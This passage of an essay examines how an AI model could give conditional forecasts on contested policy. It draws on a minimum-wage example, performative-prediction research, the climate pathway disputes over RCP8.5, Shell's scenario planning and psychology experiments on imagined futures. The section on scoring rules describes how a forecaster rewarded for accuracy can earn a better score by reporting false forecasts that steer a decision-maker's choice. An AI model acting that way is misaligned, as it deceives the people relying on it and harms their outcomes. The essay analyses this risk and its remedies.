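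The most serious problem for an assistant is the choice of outcome and condition. Betz holds that values may decide which questions scientists investigate, so long as they don't affect how scientists justify the answers. Conditional forecasts about job losses and about low-paid workers' incomes could therefore both satisfy his ideal, even though the choice between them can favour one side. His position is a reasonable defence of a scientist's objectivity, but meeting his ideal doesn't make an assistant neutral.

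Betz's frank scientist partly avoids this problem because the politicians have already identified the options. Similarly, a user who asks whether the bill will eliminate jobs has already chosen which outcome to forecast. But if the user asks "what would the bill do?", the assistant must choose the outcomes, and the value-free ideal provides no guidance on how to do so.

Betz also mentions, but doesn't try to answer, a separate criticism of value-free science, that some terms mix description and judgement. "Job losses" comes close to being such a term. In the running example, it would cover a 1% fall in employment even if restaurants and shops dismissed nobody and just left vacancies unfilled. "Slower hiring" might describe the same outcome but sound much less alarming.

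### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The second argument concerns accuracy. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it, provided that their reactions vary smoothly with the forecast. Herbert Simon made the same case for election predictions that year. The forecaster looks for a forecast that comes true once everyone has responded to it, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

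To illustrate this with the minimum-wage bill, suppose everybody hears the same bare odds of job losses, and each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the bill's chance of passing by two points, so that its chance is 89% minus twice the forecast. The chances of job losses are still 40% with the bill and 25% without it.

| Published odds of job losses | Bill's chance of passing | Actual chance of job losses |
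|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | about 31% |
| 29.5% | 30% | 29.5% |
| 35% | 19% | about 28% |

Only a forecast of 29.5% comes true. To find it, the forecaster needs to know how the public will react as well as how the bill affects jobs. The conditional pair can be forecast without knowing the public's reaction, because the 40% and 25% are the same in every row.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if published. Suppose wavering senators join whichever side looks likely to win, so the bill has a 90% chance of passing if the published odds are 90%, and a 10% chance if they are 10%. Either forecast would be accurate, and a forecaster who picks one largely decides what happens to the bill. No standard of accuracy can make that choice neutral. A pair of forecasts about jobs, one if the bill passes and one if it fails, avoids the choice because it doesn't predict the vote.

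There may also be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without it one always occurs. If the forecast is 80%, they impose distancing, so the true chance is 0%. If the forecast is 30%, or exactly 50%, they do nothing, so the true chance is 100%. Every possible forecast is wrong because the policy response jumps at 50% instead of varying smoothly.

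Now suppose the forecaster gives two conditional forecasts, a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Policymakers impose distancing because its number is lower, and they see few cases. Both forecasts are correct, although nobody will observe what would have happened without distancing, and both would have been correct had policymakers chosen differently. Boeken and colleagues note that the IPCC's temperature projections under different emissions scenarios are a real example of conditional forecasts.

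The pair of forecasts still influences the decision in this example. The imaginary policymakers care only about case numbers, so a pair about cases leads them to impose distancing. If they cared only about unemployment and saw a pair about that, they might well refuse. Both pairs could be correct, so the problem of who chooses which outcome to forecast remains.

### What the pair needs to stay correct

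Boeken and colleagues prove when this solution is guaranteed to work for a forecaster who knows which things can influence which, but not how strongly. A correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action named in the condition, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. If either requirement fails, a correct forecast may still exist in a particular case.

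Policy debates often break the first requirement, because politicians aren't the only people who read forecasts. Restaurant owners who hear of a 40% risk if the bill passes may expect a slump and stop hiring as soon as it passes. The forecast would then have raised the risk directly, making 40% too low. In a real epidemic, people who read that cases will soar without a distancing order may stay at home anyway, making the forecast of 100% too high.

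Legislators may also respond to the forecast by changing the bill in ways the condition doesn't cover, such as exempting small shops. Adding "as now drafted" to the condition keeps the forecast correct but makes it irrelevant to the new bill. The theorem allows a condition to combine several actions, so a forecaster could include the exemption and perhaps a tax credit for employers. But covering every combination of three yes-or-no actions takes eight forecasts.

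Confounding breaks the second requirement. In the earlier example, the bill was harmless but more likely to pass in a downturn. Suppose that publishing the pair of forecasts halves the bill's chance of passing in good times but makes no difference in a downturn, when anger about pay decides the vote. Downturns then make up four fifths of the futures in which the bill passes, up from two thirds, and the chance of job losses given that it passes rises from 40% to 44%. Publishing the forecast has therefore made it wrong, and the harmless bill now looks even worse. A causal forecast of 29.5% with or without the bill would have stayed correct.

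The problem arises when an assistant gives the same forecast to a great many people, or when a few of its readers have a vote on the bill. One reply to one user has almost no effect on a state's labour market or legislature.

### Rewarding an honest pair

Even when a correct pair of forecasts exists, a forecaster may score better by giving a false one. Boeken and colleagues show this with the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose a decision-maker wants an event to happen and takes whichever action has the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% with the first action and 25% with the second. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expected score is 0.25. If the forecaster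 falsely reports 20% for the first action, the decision-maker takes the second and the expected score falls to about 0.19.

Lying earns a better score because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss, and because the false forecast is never tested. The lie also halves the decision-maker's chance of success. The researchers prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out such incentives in general, even when the pair meets the theorem's requirements. Any company that trained a model by rewarding accurate forecasts and let people act on them would face this risk.

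They offer two main remedies, and both are awkward for contested policy. One is to reward the forecaster mostly for how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. That requires an agreed measure of a good result, which supporters and opponents of a minimum-wage bill don't have. Anyone who chose the measure would be making the value judgement that Weber wanted to leave to the person who acts.

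The other remedy is to estimate how far the forecasts are from the true chances, and to reward the forecaster for keeping that gap small. Steering people towards predictable actions then earns nothing. But the researchers' formulas need at least two observed results for each action, and a legislature passes or rejects a particular bill only once. A company would have to pool forecasts about similar bills in different states, and decide which bills were similar enough to count.

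## Climate pathways published without probabilities

Climate scientists have made conditional forecasts since at least 1988, when James Hansen and colleagues projected warming under three scenarios of future emissions. The IPCC's reports now depend on such forecasts. Each one gives the warming that would follow from a particular emissions pathway, but there is no agreed probability that the world will follow it. An assistant would do the same if it gave the 40% and 25% for the minimum-wage bill but refused to estimate the bill's chance of passing.

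### From emissions to warming

Two kinds of computer model produce the forecasts. Researchers enter assumptions about population, income, technology costs and climate policy into an integrated assessment model, which calculates emissions for each year up to 2100. Climate modellers then treat those emissions as fixed and use a climate model to calculate the warming.

A pathway is only a scenario, but climate models turn it into a conditional forecast with probabilities. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran 841 versions of a simple climate model on a pathway called Medium, in which countries keep the climate policies they had in 2025 and add no more. Median warming by 2100 was 2.9°C relative to the late nineteenth century, and 90% of the results fell between 2.2°C and 3.9°C. The chance of passing 4°C by 2150 was one in four. Hausfather's figures give the probability of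 each outcome if a pathway is followed, P(Y|A), but not the probability that the pathway will be followed, P(A).

These forecasts are also closer to causal forecasts than most policy forecasts are. Modellers set the emissions themselves, so the forecasts have no equivalent of the downturn that made the minimum-wage bill look harmful. The link from policy to emissions is weaker because it depends on disputed economics.

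The condition can also include assumptions that few readers notice. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the newest pathways on the assumption that climate change does no damage to the societies producing the emissions. They did this so that other researchers can work out the damage separately. They acknowledge that the assumption matters most for the pathways with the most warming. A complete statement of their highest forecast would begin "if governments roll back climate policy, and if three degrees of warming doesn't slow the economy".

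### The quarrel over the 2000 scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios, based on six models and four storylines about how the world might develop. None of the scenarios included new climate policy, because the terms of reference excluded it. In the scenario called A1FI, the economy grows quickly on coal, oil and gas. In B1, a richer and more equal world moves towards services and clean technology.

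The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* described scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". It warned that none of its 40 scenarios was a "best-guess" and that their spread didn't show how likely any outcome was. But the IPCC caused a quarrel by calling all the scenario groups "equally sound".

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected to the lack of probabilities in *Nature* in 2001. IPCC (2007) summarised his argument as being that decision-makers who get no probabilities from experts will inevitably supply their own, without the experts' techniques for controlling well-known biases. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, recalled that almost all the scenarios' authors defended calling them "equally sound" at an IPCC meeting in Marrakech. He thought this left an honest politician unable to weigh global warming against housing or clean water. He pointed out that a large asteroid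 could cause mass extinction, but governments don't make it their priority because they know the odds are about one in 100 million a year.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that human choices, unlike physical events, can't be given meaningful probabilities. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century to count how often people choose coal. According to the IPCC's later summary, their side argued that experts' probabilities might misrepresent the uncertainty because so much about the system is unknown or disputed.

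Nakicenovic developed the argument with the policy analyst Robert Lempert and others in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). They argued that politicians would find experts' odds most credible when the odds suited their own values and priorities. If so, publishing odds might not settle disputes between opponents.

Lempert and colleagues proposed testing each policy against a large number of scenarios to find out where it fails. Analysts can then report how likely those failures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. For example, the voter who thinks job losses would be four times as bad as higher pay is good should support the minimum-wage bill as long as it adds less than 25 percentage points to the risk of job losses. An adviser who distrusted every forecast of job losses could still report this threshold and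 leave the voter to judge whether the bill would exceed it. The method still relies on the adviser's judgement. Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts choose the models, the range of assumptions and the policies to test.

As Schneider had predicted, many researchers who worked with the 2000 scenarios assumed the probabilities they needed, according to the US Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*. They counted scenarios or spread the probability evenly over the whole range, even though the IPCC had warned that the spread didn't represent likelihood.

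The US report found the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity, such as emissions in 2100, and weakest when it tells a complicated story with many qualitative parts. A large and varied audience also needs stated likelihoods more than a few officials do, since the officials can discuss the scenarios at length with the people who develop them. Both considerations give an assistant good reason to state the odds that a bill will pass. Whether a bill passes is a much simpler matter than how the world economy develops, and an assistant's audience is very large and varied, though each user can at least ask a follow-up question.

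Some opponents of probabilities had also worried that odds on future emissions might change the behaviour that produces those emissions. The report argued that this would happen only if scenarios influenced their users extremely strongly and those users influenced global emissions extremely strongly. It also argued that there was no reason to exempt scenarios without odds from the same worry.

### Different users, different pathways

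The US report also explains why the same pathway can be essential for one decision and misleading for another. A port manager deciding how high to build a sea wall can do almost nothing about global emissions. Like the restaurant owner with the lease, the manager needs to know what will probably happen, including what governments will probably do. A manager who thinks governments will respond to worsening damage can reasonably ignore the most extreme pathways.

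Governments deciding whether to cut emissions are more like the voter, because they need to see what would happen if they did nothing, even if they are unlikely to do nothing. If analysts leave out the high-emissions pathways because they are sure governments will act, a government might see only mild futures and decide that it needn't act, when those futures depend on governments acting.

### Mapping the alternatives

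The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a way to do this. Researchers would act as mapmakers, setting out several routes, each with its aims, policies and side effects. Politicians and the public would then choose between them.

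In an earlier version of the paper, *Cartography of policy paths* (2015), Edenhofer and Kowarsch define prescription as taking a stance, openly or implicitly, on a question of values where there is no public consensus. Under that definition, a report can prescribe without recommending anything, for instance by framing the problem in a way that only one side accepts.

They also reject the idea, central to the value-free ideal, that politicians can choose the ends and leave experts to find the means. In their hypothetical example, a government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. Researchers recommend carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy, which lead to large plantations of energy crops. The plantations raise food prices, and clearing land for them releases more greenhouse gases. The government now has to consider food security, which wasn't one of its original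 aims, and it might even reconsider the 2°C goal. It couldn't have settled its priorities properly before knowing the policies' effects.

Since nobody can map every route, someone has to choose which ones to include. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". To avoid bias, they would involve politicians and other affected groups in the choice and make sure the routes reflect opposing political views. For climate policy, researchers might compare worlds with 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C of warming. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would also check a policy's actual effects after it had been introduced.

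This is a better answer to the problem of who chooses the outcomes than anything in Betz's defence of value-free science, but it is slow. Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that the work is laborious and that many governments would rather not have their policies evaluated. An assistant can't consult the public before each reply, but it could copy the form of the map by covering wages of $12, $14 and $16 and reporting effects on jobs, prices and low-paid workers' incomes.

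The proposal gives less guidance on likelihood. Edenhofer and Kowarsch suggest exploring worst cases partly because the evidence is often too ambiguous to support probabilities. Without probabilities, a reader could easily mistake a remote possibility for the expected outcome, as many people did with a pathway called RCP8.5.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5, published in 2011, was the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that researchers developed for climate modellers. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human activity would be trapping by 2100. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that the pathway assumed no climate policy and was meant to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature. In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate for this pathway was 4.3°C of warming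 by the end of the century.

RCP8.5 depended on a huge expansion of coal. That seemed realistic in 2011, when global coal use had grown by nearly 50% in a decade and clean alternatives were still expensive in most countries. But growth in emissions then slowed, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium pathway. Two researchers calculated in 2017 that RCP8.5 would need coal use to increase fivefold by 2100, which they considered "exceptionally unlikely".

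By 2020, a number of research papers were describing RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in a commentary in *Nature* that year. They argued that the pathway's developers had meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, but that some experts, policymakers and journalists were treating it as the likely result of carrying on as before. They wanted researchers who used it to label it clearly as an unlikely worst case.

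Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was misleading in two ways. It implied that a world without climate policy was the one to expect, which became less true as countries adopted policies. It also implied that RCP8.5 was a typical no-policy pathway, when it was near the top of the range. Even a reader who remembered that the forecast was conditional could therefore have had the wrong condition in mind. RCP8.5 doesn't support the 4.3°C forecast for every world without climate policy, since most no-policy scenarios of the time were lower. It supports that forecast if emissions follow this particular pathway.

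The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for the minimum-wage bill. In Hausfather's simple model, SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, leads to 4.6°C of warming in 2100, while a pathway with strong emissions cuts leads to 1.8°C. Strong policy seems to prevent 2.8°C of warming when compared with SSP5-8.5, but it prevents 1.1°C when compared with a continuation of 2025 policies.

Some uses of RCP8.5 were reasonable regardless of how likely the pathway was. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) points out in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* that the IPCC needed many model runs that reached 4°C of warming to describe a world that warm, and in practice only the highest pathway supplied them.

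### From research papers to the White House

Opponents of climate policy also took up the criticism of RCP8.5. Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump term that the conservative Heritage Foundation published in 2023, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including those based on RCP8.5. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that listed federal agencies' use of the pathway as an example of misleading science.

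The order criticized agencies for using RCP8.5 to assess a "higher" warming scenario, and added that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. But an agency can study a higher-warming scenario without calling it likely, just as an engineer can test a bridge against an unlikely flood. The passage gave no evidence that the agencies had presented RCP8.5 as likely, though it would have been a fair criticism of the papers that called the pathway "business as usual".

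The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?*, thought the order had described RCP8.5 inaccurately but was right to object to the pathway's continued misuse. He found about 17,000 articles on Google Scholar that used it from 2018 to 2021, and 16,900 from 2022 to 2025, although 2025 wasn't yet half over. These counts are good evidence that the pathway remained popular, but they don't separate legitimate uses from misleading ones.

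Pielke also argues that choosing a worst case is itself political. People who want strong climate policy have a reason to include the most extreme future they can defend, while their opponents have a reason to exclude it. They may also disagree about what "worst" means. The RCP8.5 world is very hot but very rich, and some people would prefer it to a cooler world with widespread poverty.

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 had "become implausible", because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. On 16 May, Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

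As McSweeney and colleagues explain, the IPCC had made no such admission. It published the 2000 scenarios itself, but outside research groups developed RCP8.5 and later pathways. The more important error is about what a conditional forecast means. The IPCC forecast that warming would reach about 4.3°C if emissions followed RCP8.5. Emissions haven't followed it, so the forecast remains untested.

The conditional part of the forecast barely changed. The IPCC's best estimate was 4.3°C for RCP8.5 in 2013 and 4.4°C for SSP5-8.5 in its next round of reports, even as scientists came to see such high emissions as much less likely. Likewise, a forecast of the minimum-wage bill's effects can stay the same when the bill's chance of passing changes. Someone who had reduced RCP8.5 to "scientists expect more than four degrees" would understandably take the scenario's retirement as an admission that scientists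 had been wrong.

Climate scientists partly disagree about why the pathway became implausible. Chris Smith, one of the designers of the new set, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was a plausible future in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future" by curbing emissions. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and current policies to real reductions in emissions, and the rest to a baseline that was never particularly likely. If he is right, supporters of climate policy can claim some, but less than half, of the credit for avoiding the RCP8.5 future.

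### Seven new pathways, still without odds

The new set has seven pathways. The table gives Hausfather's estimates of warming for each, with the range that contains 90% of his model's results.

| Pathway | Condition | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back current climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High emissions until mid-century, then a fall to net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
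| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts that are likely to keep warming below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | Cuts that exceed 1.5°C by as little as plausible, then return to about that level | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts that exceed 1.5°C by more, then net removal of greenhouse gases | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |

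The designers have dropped the pathways that assumed no climate policy, so current policy is now the natural baseline. The range has also narrowed at the bottom, because emissions didn't fall after 2020 as the lowest of the old pathways had assumed. At the top, the change is partly in timing. Schmidt notes that the High pathway reaches the level of trapped energy that gave RCP8.5 its name, but about 20 years later.

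Van Vuuren and colleagues again decline to give probabilities. They say the probabilistic emissions forecasts that other researchers have recently produced rest on subjective judgements that the field doesn't widely share. They require only that every pathway be plausible, meaning it has a "non-negligible likelihood" of occurring, but they concede that "plausibility is a subjective judgment" too.

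If subjectivity rules out probabilities, it seems to rule out judgements of plausibility too. Calling a pathway plausible means saying that its probability is above some minimum, which Van Vuuren and colleagues don't specify. They also, in effect, give a rough ranking by likelihood when they say that they expect people to consider High and Very Low less likely than the pathways in between, because they designed both to be as extreme as is plausible.

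Readers can easily fill in the missing probabilities from other sources. The designers warn that Medium isn't a "most likely" scenario, but Detlef van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that the world is "now on a trajectory to 2.5–3C of warming", and Medium's 2.9°C falls within that range. A planner who reads both statements will probably use Medium as a best guess.

*Global-Change Scenarios* describes an informal rule among developers to publish an even number of scenarios, because people given an odd number tend to pick the middle one and treat it as a confident forecast. The new set has seven pathways, including one called Medium, which makes this mistake more tempting.

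### Missing odds or a forgotten condition

One explanation for what went wrong with RCP8.5 is that the experts withheld the odds. Van Vuuren now says it was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario", but modellers received it as one of four pathways with no probabilities attached. A port manager who needs to know what will probably happen can't find out from conditional forecasts alone. The manager has to supply the missing probabilities, as users of the 2000 scenarios did, and the phrase "business as usual" made it easy to assume that RCP8.5 was the likely pathway.

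The other explanation is that users dropped the condition. The IPCC's warnings in 2000 were very clear, and RCP8.5's developers had stated that it assumed no climate policy. Schmidt complains that banks and consultants still used later projections "as if they were real predictions", and that people planning for climate change often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely. If this explanation is right, adding probabilities might not have helped, because users could have ignored those too.

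Published odds could also have been wrong. Schneider says that of the thousands of people he asked in his audiences, no more than half a dozen thought the egalitarian B1 scenario was more probable than A1FI, a world of fossil fuels and personal gain. But A1FI leads to 4.6°C of warming in Hausfather's model, well above the highest pathway that the designers now consider plausible. Under 2025 policies, emissions in 2100 would be about 9 billion tonnes of carbon a year, much closer to B1's 5 billion than to the 30 billion in A2, another high scenario. The audiences may have been wrong about emissions even if they were right about greed. In 2011, after a decade of rapid growth in coal, experts might well have given RCP8.5 a substantial probability too.

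We can't tell from the history whether missing probabilities or forgotten conditions matter more, because nobody published a comparable set of pathways with probabilities. Missing probabilities probably account for more of the mistakes among planners, who needed them. A forgotten condition better explains Trump's post, in which he treated a forecast about one pathway as a prediction of what would happen. The pathways' names made the condition easier to forget, since people outside the field can't infer anything about policy from "RCP8.5". "High" is clearer, but readers still can't tell from it that governments would have to abandon their existing policies.

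An assistant can avoid much of this more easily than the IPCC can. The chance that a legislature passes a bill this year is far easier to estimate than the course of emissions to 2100. An assistant can also revise its estimate daily, whereas Schmidt says that updating the climate pathways seems to take a decade. Finally, an assistant can repeat the condition every time it gives a number.

The climate case raises a doubt about one detail of the proposal, that the assistant should give the bill's chance of passing only to users who ask for it. Many users of the climate pathways assumed their own odds, often without saying so. If users of an assistant do the same, it would be safer to volunteer at least a rough likelihood, such as "about 40% if the bill passes, which looks unlikely at the moment". The drawback is that the reply then includes a forecast of who will win the vote, which may discourage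 people from taking part.

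## Scenario planning in business and epidemics

Companies used scenarios for planning well before the IPCC did, and the best-known method comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Like the IPCC, Shell's planners left out probabilities, but their purpose was to change how managers thought about the future. In *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) cite a US government report's estimate that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process.

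### Shell's method

In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised system that planned its business six years ahead. The economist Pierre Wack, who directed the company's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, thought such systems failed when managers most needed them. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will look much like today, so they do well in quiet years but miss the big changes that make a whole strategy obsolete.

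Wack began by separating what was already determined from what was uncertain. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict that high water will reach Rishikesh within two days and the cities downstream soon after. Shell's planners looked for similar certainties in the oil market. They found no country with both ample oil and a strong motive to pump it as fast as the West wanted. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but couldn't usefully spend much more money, while Indonesia needed money but had much less oil. By 1973 the planners treated a steep price rise as determined, though they didn't know when it would come, how large it would be or how governments would react.

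The next step was to write a few consistent futures around those uncertainties. In one group of scenarios from 1972, oil ran short by about 1975, and the responses ranged from free markets to government control to no solution at all. In another group, the world found enough oil. One of these scenarios needed three "miracles", and the first was that explorers would find large reserves in every oil region at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each region. If there were three regions and the discoveries were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. Wack included this scenario to show managers how much luck their existing plans required.

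Unlike many American planners, Wack and his colleague Ted Newland avoided attaching probabilities to the scenarios and asked only that each one be plausible. Wack didn't apply this rule strictly, since he called the shortage scenarios the most likely outcome. Shell managers who saw three scenarios tended to choose the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the company usually wrote two. The designers of climate pathways later worried about the same problem.

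Finally, managers tested their plans against each scenario. Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to check their strategies against two versions of the shortage, and then against a future in which the world muddled through. In 1973 the planners added "phantom" scenarios, in which the shortage came five or fifteen years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

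The restaurant owner from the minimum-wage example could use the same test. If the lease is affordable at wages of $12, $14 and $16, the owner can sign it without knowing the odds that the bill will pass. The odds matter only if the lease is affordable at some of those wages but not others. The method is less useful to a voter, because Shell's scenarios described events the company couldn't control, while a voter helps decide whether the bill passes.

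Wack openly wanted to overturn managers' view of the world. Newland later described the work to Wilkinson and Kupers as trying to "manipulate people into being open-minded". That may be acceptable inside a company that employs planners to challenge its managers. An assistant that chose scenarios to overturn a user's view of minimum wages would steer the user, which OpenAI's rules forbid.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

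The usual evidence for scenario planning is that Shell was ready for the October 1973 oil crisis when its competitors were not. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, also credit Shell's planners with anticipating the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but concede that the planners underestimated China's rise and the scale of global terrorism.

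Two of those three authors worked for Shell. A list of successful scenarios also means little without a count of the ones that didn't come true. Shell has produced dozens of scenarios. In one from 1977, "Carter Miracle", the US president's moral leadership restored the world's confidence. Shell didn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, so nobody can check whether the ones that came true were the ones it had considered likely.

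Even Shell's success in 1973 was partial. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. The 1973 set did better, but some managers accepted it only after the embargo had begun.

Researchers have rarely tested whether scenario planning works. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) counts 23 ways of building scenarios and says that few have been tested for effectiveness. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for experiments on managers' judgement and found three, all with students (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). After using scenarios, business students in one experiment gave wider ranges for their forecasts, a sign of less confidence, while psychology students in another became more confident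 in theirs. A field study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but that may be because strong companies are more likely to use it.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran three experiments of their own with experts on freight transport, including company executives and government planners. Each expert said whether a public agency should make certain investments, such as new roads or rail lines, over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert one scenario to discuss in detail in a small group. Everyone then saw all the scenarios and heard how the investments had fared in each.

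Working through a single scenario pulled people's judgements towards it. In the second experiment, when experts changed their opinion of an investment that suited their scenario, 63% of the changes were towards a more favourable view, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69% of the changes were towards a less favourable view, compared with 53% of all changes. The questions were about the next 30 years in general, and the scenarios were assigned to experts at random. The effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because the groups themselves voted on which investments were useful or wasteful in their scenario, and people may have wanted to stay consistent with their votes.

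The experts' average confidence barely changed after they saw all the scenarios, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Seeing the scenarios may have made them more cautious about committing money. In the third experiment, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of funding projects fell from 65% to 50%. There was no control group, so a day of discussion without any scenarios might have had the same effect.

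In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), people played a strategy game in which they could succeed only by changing course. Working through several scenarios helped players abandon a strategy that no longer worked, though the benefit depended on how well they had done earlier. This is better evidence than Shell's history because the game had a measurable result. Still, researchers know much more about how scenarios change opinions than about whether they improve decisions in real organisations.

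### What imagining a future does to judgement

Shell's planners hoped that a vivid story would make managers take a neglected possibility seriously. Psychologists have found that such a story can also make people think the possibility is more likely, even when it contains no new evidence.

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well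 made no difference. Carroll interpreted the results to mean that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can picture it.

Later experiments support that explanation and show its limits. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, 1982), some homeowners imagined enjoying cable television, while others only heard about its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Steven Sherman and colleagues, 1985), students imagined catching an invented illness. They thought they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely if the symptoms were vague and hard to picture.

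Extra detail can also make a forecast more convincing when it should make it less so. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported questioning 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first plus another condition. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension they might not have thought of.

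This error, the conjunction fallacy, doesn't appear in every test. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people made it when they estimated percentages of men with heart disease, but only 25% did when they estimated how many men out of 100. Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) tested 1,032 people in a repeat of a later experiment, using short descriptions of two imaginary characters. They found the error with one description but not the other.

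In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that working through scenarios made specialists' probability estimates less coherent. He had them estimate the chances of different futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for Japan's economy. They then worked through scenarios that could lead to each future and estimated again. They now rated the detailed possibilities as more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among specialists who drew on many different ideas. They were otherwise his better forecasters, but they could think of a convincing route to almost any outcome.

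A simple remedy is to make the probabilities of all the options total 100%. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, Tetlock's later forecasting project taught this to some volunteers, along with scenario thinking, which included exploring assumptions and considering best and worst cases. Collins describes the project's training, which took less than an hour a year, as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement.

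If an assistant calls a scenario "plausible" instead of giving its odds, many users may still take it to mean fairly likely. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) told 264 people the current UK house price, about £264,000, and asked for high and low values a year later. They asked some people for "surprising" values, others for "plausible" ones and others for "probable" ones. The average gap between the high and low values was roughly £190,000 for "surprising", £90,000 for "plausible" and £75,000 for "probable". When the question was about Covid-19 deaths, the ranges for "plausible" and "probable" didn't reliably differ.

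For the minimum-wage bill, the most direct risk is that users who read a detailed account of what happens "if the bill passes" will overestimate its chance of passing. A user who raises that estimate from 30% to 50% will also raise their estimate of the overall risk of job losses, from 29.5% to 32.5%. Detail can also make the job losses themselves seem more likely. "The bill passes, restaurants install ordering screens, and jobs disappear" may sound more probable than "the bill passes and jobs disappear", although the added event makes it less probable. Such detail is hard to avoid because assistants usually explain their forecasts.

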